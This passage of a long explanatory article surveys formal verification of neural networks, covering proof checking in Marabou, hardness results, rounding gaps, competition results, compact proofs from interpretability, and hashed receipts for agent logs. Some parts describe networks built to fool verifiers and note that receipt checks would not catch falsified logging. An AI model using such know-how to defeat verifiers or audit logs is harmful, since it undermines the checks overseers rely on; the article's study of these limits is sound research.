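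The tests also left out the ReLU lemmas. The team has programmed the rules for these lemmas in Imandra but has not yet proved them correct. The team considers the lemmas essential for larger queries, so the checker's guarantee does not yet cover the kind of proof that larger networks need.

### Smaller proofs

Marabou stores each lemma as soon as it finds it, but many turn out to be unnecessary. In November 2025 Isac and colleagues published a method for removing the unnecessary ones. It starts from the vector at a leaf and looks up which bounds the weighted sum uses. If a bound came from a lemma, the method keeps that lemma and examines its proof in the same way. Marabou can delete any lemma that this search never reaches.

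The second step uses the slack in the remaining proofs to remove more lemmas. Suppose the weighted sum at a leaf is at most −2, and one lemma contributes −1 of that. Without the lemma, the sum is at most −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed at that leaf. The method removes lemmas in order of contribution, smallest first, and stops before the sum could reach zero.

The table shows the average effect of both steps on six sets of queries. Proof size is the number of vectors for leaves and lemmas together, and the times are for Marabou's own checker.

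| Task | Network | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 300 ReLUs | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Control systems | 65 to 198 ReLUs | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 ReLUs | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Altered sentences | 128 ReLUs | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Wine types | 112 units of three kinds | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
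| Robot navigation | 32 ReLUs | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |

The digit network's proofs have fewer vectors than most but take by far the longest to check, presumably because each vector has an entry for every equation and this network has the most equations. Before the reduction, finding these proofs took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking them took longer. With the reduction, the extra analysis slowed the search to 1,583 seconds, but checking took only about a sixth of that time.

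Memory was as much of an obstacle as time. With 16 GB, the original method proved the property in 82 of the 180 aircraft queries and ran out of memory on 57. The first step alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107. The 29 queries still unsolved hit the five-hour time limit.

The team included every benchmark from the annual verification competition on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well. The largest network has 1,750 ReLUs, and 67 of the 189 queries about it ran out of time even after both steps.

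### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, every value that passes between neurons is a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, but often too large to enumerate, so an exact proof again has to cover many inputs at once, using logic instead of linear algebra.

Each neuron tests whether enough of its inputs have particular values. Suppose a neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1, and outputs 1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 is at least 0. This happens exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is 1", "x₂ is 0" and "x₃ is 1" are true. If the neuron outputs 0, at most one of the statements is true, so the solver can conclude that x₁ and x₃ are not both 1. A proof is a list of such conclusions, each with the facts it follows from, that ends in a contradiction.

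Solvers for logical formulas usually need each neuron translated into many simple either-or statements, so a network with a few hundred neurons can become a formula with millions of statements. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), Yang, Tan and colleagues instead keep each neuron as a single counting rule in the solver, the proof and the checker. They have formally verified the checker down to its machine code.

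They tested it on 960 robustness queries about whether changing a limited number of input bits can alter the network's output. No such change exists for 125 of them. With a limit of 500 seconds per tool, the solver found a proof for all 125, and the checker confirmed 124. A leading solver that used the standard translation solved only 77. Another, which works with weighted sums of bits, solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 of the proofs in time.

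Yang and colleagues state only that the networks vary in size, so it is hard to tell how large a network the method can certify. They describe earlier logic-based methods as limited to hundreds of neurons and a few layers, and say that Jia and Rinard's solver, MiniSatCS, reached thousands of neurons. MiniSatCS also solved all 960 queries, but it doesn't produce proofs. The results show that proof checking is practical on this benchmark, but not that it works for networks with thousands of neurons.

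Work on the checker also exposed a bug in the solver. When the solver rewrote a counting rule in its opposite form, it failed to update part of its records and could then draw false conclusions. The team says the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

The same software can estimate how many altered inputs change the output, and it certified such estimates for 827 of the 960 queries. These certificates are not exact, because the method relies on random choices. With the settings tested, it guarantees only that an estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. The proofs confirm that the program followed the procedure correctly for the random choices it made.

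### What users still have to trust

A checked proof still requires trust, but in fewer and simpler things, the first of which is the checker. Marabou's own checker is short but hasn't been proven correct. The Imandra checker has been, but users have to trust Imandra itself. For binarized networks, the proof extends to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler either.

The second is the encoding, the translation of the network and the specification into a query. A checker confirms that the query has no solution, but it does not check whether the query describes the right network. Suppose the network is relu(x) + 2 relu(−x) and the translation drops the factor of 2. The two-case proof above then passes every check, yet the real network outputs 2 at x = −1. In the 2022 version, Marabou also simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so users had to trust that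 step too. Desmartin's team plan to close part of this gap with a verified translation from a specification language.

The third is the arithmetic, because even a proof checked with unlimited precision is usually about the theoretical network rather than the deployed one. This makes no difference for the absolute-value network. Changing a sign and adding zero never need rounding in float32, so the deployed network also stays at or below 1. Proofs for networks with ordinary trained weights usually need an added margin for rounding error. Binarized networks avoid the problem because their neurons only count bits.

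## Why are exact certificates rare for large networks?

In the evaluations above, the largest network with a checked Marabou proof has 1,750 ReLUs, while large language models have billions of weights. Faster computers and better algorithms can narrow this gap, but two other problems have little to do with computing power. The network that runs usually differs slightly from the network in the proof, and for many tasks nobody can write down what a correct answer is.

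### Domains too large to enumerate

A network with 64 binary inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A computer that could run the network a billion times per second, far faster than any large network runs today, would take about 585 years to check them all. A million such computers would take about five hours, so an auditor with a large budget could still do it.

There are too many possible images to check every one. About 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different grey images can be made with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 brightness levels, and dividing them among a million computers would still leave each with about 10¹⁸⁸². Restricting the domain to small changes to one image still leaves too many to check. If every pixel may stay as it is or move one level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions, or about 10³⁷⁴.

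Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that checks a billion prompts per second would take almost 200 years to check just the four-token prompts.

A proof was possible for the Luhn network despite its huge domain because the auditors could see from the weights that the output depends on a single total. Ordinary training rarely leaves such visible structure, and without it the auditor has to rely on a verifier's general-purpose search.

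### Any logic puzzle can become a network

A verifier handles whole regions of inputs at once, but the number of regions can double with every ReLU. There is probably no algorithm that always avoids this exponential growth, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) credits this result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "a or not b", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such lists, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The hardness proof translates any list of clauses into a network, so a fast verifier could also be used to solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

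One way to do this uses an input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

- For each clause, relu(1 − the sum of its parts), where a variable counts as x and a negated variable as 1 − x. This is 1 if every part is false and 0 if at least one is true.
- For each variable, x − relu(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between.

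No term is negative, so the total z is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The claim "z is above 0 for every input" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

No assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "not a or b", "a or not b" and "not a or not b". Their terms are, in order, relu(1 − a − b), relu(a − b), relu(b − a) and relu(a + b − 1). All four are zero at a = b = ½, so the clause terms alone would falsely indicate a solution. The variable terms add ½ each, raising z to 1, its minimum over the domain.

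This network has one hidden layer and one output. The problem stays hard with a single input as well, as long as the network can be deep. Consider the function

T(y) = relu(2y) − relu(4y − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Let the first variable be true if x is above ½, the second if T(x) is above ½, the third if T(T(x)) is, and so on. For two variables, the inputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give all four combinations. Each further application of T uses two more ReLUs and doubles the number of combinations. A steep ramp around ½ converts each comparison into a 0 or a 1, and the variable terms reject the few values in between. By contrast, a network with one input and a single hidden layer of n ReLUs has at most n + 1 linear pieces, which a verifier can check one by one.

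Narrow layers don't help either. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is still NP-complete (as hard as satisfiability, but no harder) when no layer has more than four units. With up to six units per layer, the same is true for smooth activation functions such as GELU, even if the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases.

A network that violates its specification always has a short counterexample, but a correct ReLU network may not have a proof that is short and quick to check. If every correct ReLU network had one, every unsolvable logic puzzle would also have a short, quickly checked proof that it has no solution, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

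### Networks applied repeatedly

A network that steers a vehicle runs many times a second, and each output affects the next input. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version of this, in which a ReLU network turns four numbers into four others and receives its output as its next input. A user might want to know whether any starting point in one region ever reaches another, such as a set of unsafe states. This problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for all such networks.

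The proof constructs a network that imitates any given Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The network stores a long stretch of tape as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 on the tape and 3 for each 1. For an endless tape, a number that starts with 1 lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and a number that starts with 3 lies between 5/6 and 1. A ReLU network's output cannot jump suddenly, but the gap between the two ranges lets the network tell the digits apart. Two of the four numbers store the tape to the left and right of the machine's current position, along with its internal state. A third is working space.

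Most points in the starting region contain other digits and do not represent any tape. To handle these, the fourth number starts at zero and rises permanently once the machine reads an invalid digit. If the target region requires this number to be zero and the machine to have stopped, the network reaches the target only if the machine stops on a valid tape. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will stop.

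A time limit makes the problem decidable, though not necessarily easy. If the number of steps is no larger than the description of the network, the problem is NP-complete. But a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ steps takes only 101 digits to write, and if such limits are allowed, the problem is NEXP-complete and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

These theorems are about all networks of a given kind, so none of them shows that a particular network is hard to verify. For example, the gene finder from *Spec2Weights* also runs for an unlimited number of steps, but its proof needed only three states. The undecidability result assumes exact fractions. A network whose state is four float32 numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so it must eventually repeat one, and an algorithm could in principle check every possible run. In practice, 2¹²⁸ is about 3 × 10³⁸, which is too many states to check.

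### Estimates that loosen with depth

How hard it is to certify a particular network exactly depends largely on how many of its ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the domain. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls these ReLUs unstable. A verifier can replace every other ReLU with a linear function without losing exactness, but for each unstable one it has to either split the problem in two or use an approximation.

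The simplest estimate gives each value a lower and an upper limit. In the absolute-value network, with x between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because at least one of them is always 0. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a better method, which bounds each ReLU with straight lines. Here, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and proves that the sum is at most 1, without treating positive and negative x separately.

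Estimates get worse as they pass through more layers. The function T from the hardness proof maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, however often it is applied. With simple lower and upper limits, the estimate after one application is −2 to 2, and after ten it is −2,046 to 1,024. Straight-line bounds are tighter, but Das and colleagues note that these bounds also lose precision at every unstable ReLU, and that the losses compound across layers until the final bounds are often too loose to prove anything. Splitting restores the precision, but the number of cases then grows again.

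Reusing parts of one proof for the next query saves only a little of this work. A reusable piece has to allow for every ReLU that is unstable in any of the queries it covers, and if the unstable ReLUs differ widely between queries, the piece becomes too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues' method was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of reusing proofs.

### The network in the proof and the network in use

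In 2021 Jia and Rinard showed that the gap between the theoretical and the deployed network matters in practice. A complete verifier had declared a trained image classifier robust around certain images, but in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* they found altered images within the permitted range that the running network mislabelled. The same year, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues constructed networks whose actual robustness was very different from what a leading verifier computed. A tiny random change to the weights defeated their construction, but they expected others to be possible.

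A verifier that accounts for its own rounding can still give wrong guarantees if it ignores rounding in the deployed network. In 2025, Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers of this kind on networks built to deceive them, which behaved differently depending on the order or precision of the operations. Every verifier gave a wrong guarantee for some deployment. Rounding rarely changes an ordinary network's output by much, but an exact certificate must hold without exception, and a buyer cannot assume that a network is ordinary.

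Besides rounding, differences can arise because the ONNX exchange format does not formally define what its operations compute, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. The ONNX documentation for convolution consists of one sentence and refers readers to other software for the details.

Researchers also simplify networks to make them verifiable, and the resulting proofs apply only to the simplified versions. Ladner and colleagues list several cases in the 2026 competition. The vision transformers have fewer layers and attention heads than usual and a different type of normalisation. In an object detector, a much smaller network replaces the part that analyses the image. A database index that originally chose between several networks became a single larger network because verifiers could not handle the choice.

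### Requirements that nobody can write down

Nobody has written a specification for "a harmless answer". Whether advice on handling a chemical is harmless depends on who asks for it and what they do with it, and the prompt and the answer don't reliably reveal either.

A lack of suitable notation is only a small part of the reason exact certificates are rare for large networks. In 2025 Cordeiro and colleagues complained that VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, could refer to only one network at a time, and that a one-line definition of robustness took a couple of thousand lines to express. Version 2.0 followed in 2026 with a formal grammar, nonlinear conditions and support for several networks, which helps people who already know what they want to prove.

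Researchers usually replace the requirement with one that a computer can evaluate. One benchmark in the competition concerns a network that generates images of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance. There is no formula for "this image shows a vehicle 20 metres away", so a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. An image with no recognisable vehicle would pass if the second network still gave a close enough estimate. Someone could similarly define a harmless answer as one that a trained judge model gives a low risk score, but any mistakes in the judge's scores would then carry over to the proof.

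The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, has a related limitation, because its proofs cover two classifiers but not the language model that supplies their inputs. One classifier identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other identifies medical queries. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate variants of a sentence by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use a verifier to try to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. A rewording they did not generate may fall outside the box.

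### What verifiers achieve now

The 2026 competition was considerably larger than the previous one, for which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. This time 13 tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It reported that the property held in 1,982 cases and found counterexamples in 1,182. Its results on five of the benchmarks vary a good deal:

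| Task | Parameters | Property | Holds | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules for the advice in given situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Stable, monotonic or within a given range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Road image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | Estimated distance matches the request | 8 | 12 | 1 |
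| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | Same label after small changes | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |

A few years ago some of the aircraft queries took days, but three tools now solve all of them with a limit of about two minutes per query. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks that generate road images have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so the verifier can divide up the input domain instead of the ReLUs. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, comes with 18 queries, some of which allow changes to only one pixel.

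The overall figure of 94% somewhat overstates the field's capabilities. The two safeNLP classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters each and account for 1,080 of the queries, almost a third. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline tool, solved 46% of all queries. The transformers tested are much smaller than those behind chatbots. The two in the vision-transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, label only about 60% of images correctly, and have to withstand changes of at most one brightness level per pixel.

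Another benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 queries about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and ran out of time on 2,994. One task had two versions of the network. The wider one was more accurate on ordinary images (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier proved it correct and robust on fewer of them (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network, more than twice the rate for the narrower one. If the wider network were robust on all of those images, its true figure would be 74.6%, higher than the narrower network's under the same assumption. Its lower score may therefore reflect the limits of the verifier rather than a weaker network. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 queries from this set, many of them chosen for their difficulty.

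Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong results, a category that also includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate had 955, and its author attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Five tools had none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck.

A clean record shows only that nobody found an error in the tool's answers. SobolBox looks for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds stay within the limit. Its author describes these results as unsound. On the 21 queries about road images, it received two penalties but got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. The ninth was apparently for the query that the leading tools could not solve. SobolBox's answer may be correct, but it had no proof, and it got the points because no other tool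 found a counterexample.

Some benchmarks are designed to expose such errors. One translates logic puzzles with known answers into networks much like the one above, and another contains counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. The mathematics behind a verifier can also be wrong, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such mistakes. Its program checks the rule that a verifier uses for each type of operation, but not the code that implements the rules. The result applies to networks of any size. The competition does not yet require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds, but the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

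### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers think formal guarantees could still be the basis of safety for very capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, always relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification.

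Tegmark and Omohundro made a related argument in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people could have a powerful AI they do not trust search for the proof, then check it themselves with a proof checker. They would not have to prove anything about the AI's billions of weights, because the AI could write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program is safe, and people would run only that program.

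The competition offers some support for this. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Vibecheck solved 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner. But it mostly combines known techniques, so its result is better evidence that AI can build verification software than that AI can overcome the hardness of the problem.

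Sceptics mainly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about a mathematical model, not the world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model accurately. A better proof search would not change this, because checking whether a model is accurate requires observation.

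The competition's control problems offer evidence for both sides. One benchmark combines a controller, the equations of motion and a safety condition into a single network, and tests whether the condition holds throughout a bounded set of states. This is a small example of combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. The leading tools proved the property in six of the 12 cases and refuted it in the other six, but these systems have only two to six state variables. In another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, a trained network replaces the drone's physics so that the verifier only has to handle ReLUs. The proof then applies to the network's approximation of the physics, and only measurements can show how closely a real drone matches it.

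The optimists' case is therefore strongest for machines with well-understood physics and weakest for systems that talk to strangers about any topic. The safeNLP team suggests a more modest use of proofs for such systems, in which a small verified classifier screens the inputs to a large unverified model. The guarantee would cover the classifier's decisions within the chosen boxes, but not the large model's answers to inputs the classifier lets through.

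## When does the size of a trace measure the length of a proof?

The invented audit record includes an 8 MB trace of 20,000 runs of the arithmetic network, at 400 bytes per run. A trace of all 327,680 runs, recorded the same way, would take up about 131 MB and would prove that the network makes no errors. The 8 MB trace is smaller because it leaves out most of the inputs, so it is not a shorter proof of the same claim.

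A "trace" can be either the record of a calculation that, together with a theorem, proves something about every input in a domain, or a log of what a system did on particular occasions. An auditor can report the size of either in bytes or operations, but this size approximates the length of a proof only if the trace comes with such a theorem.

### A theorem plus a calculation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, build proofs from two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem Q, which states that this number is never higher than the network's accuracy, the share of inputs in the domain that it gets right:

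for every network M of a given design: C(M) ≤ accuracy(M).

Q applies to good and bad networks alike, so someone has to prove it only once. To learn about a particular network M, one runs C on its weights. If C returns 0.95, the trace of that run proves C(M) = 0.95, and Q then implies that M is right on at least 95% of the domain.

In the routing network, for example, the correct port never depends on 12 of the 32 address bits. C could first check whether the network's weights for these bits are all zero, and return 0 if any is not. Otherwise it would run the network on the 2²⁰ patterns of the other bits and return the share of correct answers. The result can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are, so Q holds. The trace contains about a million runs instead of 4.3 billion.

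Such a proof has no probability of error, but its claim may be weaker than those in earlier sections. A bound of 1 means the network makes no errors, while a bound of 0.95 allows it to be wrong on up to 5% of inputs.

The weights alone take up much more space than any reasonable Q, so Gross and colleagues use the length of the trace to approximate the length of the whole proof. They assume a proof system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length.

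### Three proofs about the same networks

The team tested the idea on 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting points to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has one layer, no ReLUs and 8,320 weights, slightly fewer than the arithmetic network. On average, they answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, which leaves about 13,000 wrong answers per network. A claim of no errors would therefore be false for at least some of them.

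The researchers first worked out how the trained networks find the largest number, a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability. Each network divides a total attention of 1 among the four numbers and combines information about them in proportion to their shares. A number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so a 53 gets about 40 times as much attention as a 50. Another part of the network takes the number that gets the most attention and copies it to the output. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output both have little effect.

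The brute-force proof uses none of this. C runs the network on every sequence and returns its exact accuracy after about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The cubic proof checks far fewer sequences. Take the sequence 20, 35, 50, 10, and compare the correct answer, 50, with any wrong one. If the order of the numbers is ignored, the network prefers 50 exactly when

Σᵢ e^{sᵢ} (vᵢ + d) < 0.

Here sᵢ is the attention score of the i-th number, vᵢ is how strongly that number favours the wrong answer over the right one, and d is the same quantity for the direct path. The shares of attention are e^{sᵢ} divided by their total, which is positive, so the division doesn't change the sign.

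The sum has one term per number. Replacing 20 with a second 35, or 35 with a second 20, changes only one term, and at least one of these replacements does not lower the sum. So if the network is right on both 35, 35, 50, 10 and 20, 20, 50, 10, it is also right on 20, 35, 50, 10. C therefore only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. It is called "cubic" because there are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose these three. C also allows for the worst possible order. C takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. This bound is below the true accuracy because a single failure on a simple sequence also disqualifies other sequences that the network may get right.

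The sub-cubic proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention rises with a number's size and depends very little on the last number. C can then treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst member of the group is present. It estimates the direct path separately, as if the worst possible last number appeared every time. This takes about 2²¹ (2 million) operations, and the bound falls to 70.2%.

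The team tried 102 strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. The table shows averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one of the tricks below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path and a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

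The last three proofs are about equally long. The weakest of them confirms only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

### Why worst cases loosen the bound

A short proof cannot include every calculation, so it uses the worst case for whatever it leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. But several of these worst cases may not be able to occur together.

Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, A and B, which both depend on the last number in the sequence. If the last number is small, A is −10 and B is between 9 and 11. If it is large, A is 10 and B is between −11 and −9. The score is never below −1. But a program that minimizes each part separately adds −10 and −11, which gives a lower bound of −21.

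Moving the predictable part of B into A can reduce this loss. The average of B is 10 for small last numbers and −10 for large ones. Adding this average to A gives 0 in both cases, and what remains of B is between −1 and 1. The separate minimums are now 0 and −1, which sum to the correct answer of −1. The fourth row of the table omits this step. Including it raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

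The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and a very simple table approximates it well. But if C simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst way, its error estimate for the product is orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would solve the problem, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. The team suspects that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in a real network. In that case, even a good understanding of the main mechanism might not lead to a short and useful proof.

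A more accurate explanation does improve the bound. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simplified table.

### Operation counts instead of written-out traces

Gross and colleagues ran C on their networks and published proofs of the theorems, but did not write out any traces. At four bytes per operation, the brute-force trace would take up about 560 terabytes, the cubic trace 134 MB, and the sub-cubic trace about 8 MB, roughly the size of the invented audit trace. With Q, the sub-cubic trace would prove a bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences, whereas the audit trace contains nothing about inputs the auditor did not run.

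Four bytes per operation is an arbitrary choice, and a more detailed record would be longer. Counting operations avoids this choice. The team counted them by running the code on placeholders that contain only the dimensions of each matrix. For one computationally intensive step, which splits a matrix into simpler pieces, they counted only the operations needed to check the result. The count therefore approximates the length of the proof rather than the effort of finding it.

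Even with its trace written out, each proof would be incomplete, because the theorems are about real numbers but the team ran both C and the networks in floating point. A complete proof would also need bounds on the rounding errors in both, which the paper leaves to future work. Without these bounds, the reported accuracies are not exact certificates for the deployed networks.

### How far compact proofs have scaled

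The cubic proof also works for longer sequences. For networks that return the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. A short proof can cover a domain too large to enumerate, at least for a tiny network with a simple task.

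Later work extends to networks with ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer of such a network by running it on every input. The paper objects that this description is no shorter than the function it describes and becomes infeasible for larger inputs. It instead explains the layer as approximating an integral. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that this explanation makes it possible to bound the network's error in linear time, so doubling the size of the problem only doubles the computing time.

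Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and thus 14,400 pairs. From the real network and a proposed explanation of it, their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The idealised network treats all pairs alike, so a single run gives the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If this distance is smaller than the margin for a given pair, the real network must also be right on that pair.

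This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving should be greater for larger tasks, because the running time grows with the square of the number of rearrangements instead of the cube. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half of the 100 it proved nothing and returned 0. Wrong answers did not cause these zeros, since the brute-force check found a mean accuracy of 100%. On inspection, many of these networks turned out to work differently from the explanation.

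Wu's team requires the program to return a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so an incorrect explanation can make the bound useless but not false. An older explanation of the same 100 networks gave no useful bound for any of them.

People had to devise each of these proofs by hand for a particular kind of network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to scaling and proposes a way around it. A crosscoder is an additional network, trained to describe the values in every layer of a model as combinations of the same features. The paper sets out a procedure that could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof. It tracks how far the crosscoder's description may be from the model's true values. If the error after one layer is at most ε, the error after the next is at most

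K × ε + the new error from that layer,

where K limits how strongly the layer can magnify differences. With K = 2 throughout, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 10.24 after ten layers, even without any new errors.

The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. The bounds are informative within a single ReLU layer but not for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. A modified crosscoder can reduce this overlap, but the paper still does not expect useful bounds for a complete model. The claim to be proved is also narrower than those above, since it concerns the model's average performance on its training data, not its performance on every possible text.

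As of mid-2026, compact proofs work for small networks on mathematical tasks. For language models, they mainly measure how well researchers understand the models. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four methods of explaining networks and consider compact proofs promising for this purpose. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements, so is not a neutral judge.

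### Logs of what a system did

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use "trace" in the other sense. They study agents, which are language models that search documents and use other tools before they answer. An agent may cite a source for its answer and leave a log of its actions, but someone could attach a genuine log from one run to an answer from another.

The team's software therefore adds a receipt to each log. The receipt identifies the exact claim in the answer, the passage cited for it, the version of the document and the sequence of actions that led to the claim. It links these elements with hashes like the one in the invented audit record. The researchers tried 1,280 times to replace one of the elements with one from elsewhere, and the software detected 1,275 of these attempts.

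An average run leaves a trace of 11,243 bytes and a receipt of 1,876 bytes. There are two ways to check them:

- A replay loads the saved files, recalculates the hashes and confirms that the quoted passage is where the receipt places it. The agent does not run again. This takes 1.31 milliseconds.
- A rerun carries out the whole task again and compares the new trace with the old one. This takes 16.88 seconds, almost 13,000 times as long.

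The replay is so much faster because it checks much less. It shows that the saved files are consistent with one another, but not that the events in them took place. The method assumes that the logging software recorded events accurately. If the software added a fake search to the trace before the hashes were calculated, the replay would still succeed. A rerun gives additional evidence that the agent behaves as recorded, but it can fail even when the record is accurate, for example because a tool returns a different result the second time.

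Neither check establishes that the answer is correct. In one experiment, 99.76% of the runs passed both checks, but the agent completed only 72.78% of its tasks. A separate test examines whether the cited passage supports the claim. Its simplest version accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage, so "the bridge opened in 1932" would pass with a source that gives the year as 1923. This version accepted all 16 misleading claims that the team wrote to get past it. In a larger evaluation, a stricter version that also compares numbers, names and dates reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from 32% to 7%.

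These logs can help an investigator find out what went wrong in a particular run. But no theorem connects a few recorded runs to the agent's behaviour on other tasks, so a larger log of one run doesn't extend the conclusion to other runs.

### What sizes can compare

The sizes of two traces show which proof is shorter if both prove the same claim and record their steps in the same way. The Marabou proofs before and after removing unnecessary lemmas meet these conditions, because the network, the property and the proof format stayed the same. Counting vectors is a poor way to compare proofs about different networks, because the vectors differ in length.

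Size alone is not enough to compare traces that prove different claims. The sub-cubic proof is about 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but it guarantees an accuracy of 70.2% instead of 95.31%, so someone who needs a guarantee of 90% cannot use it.

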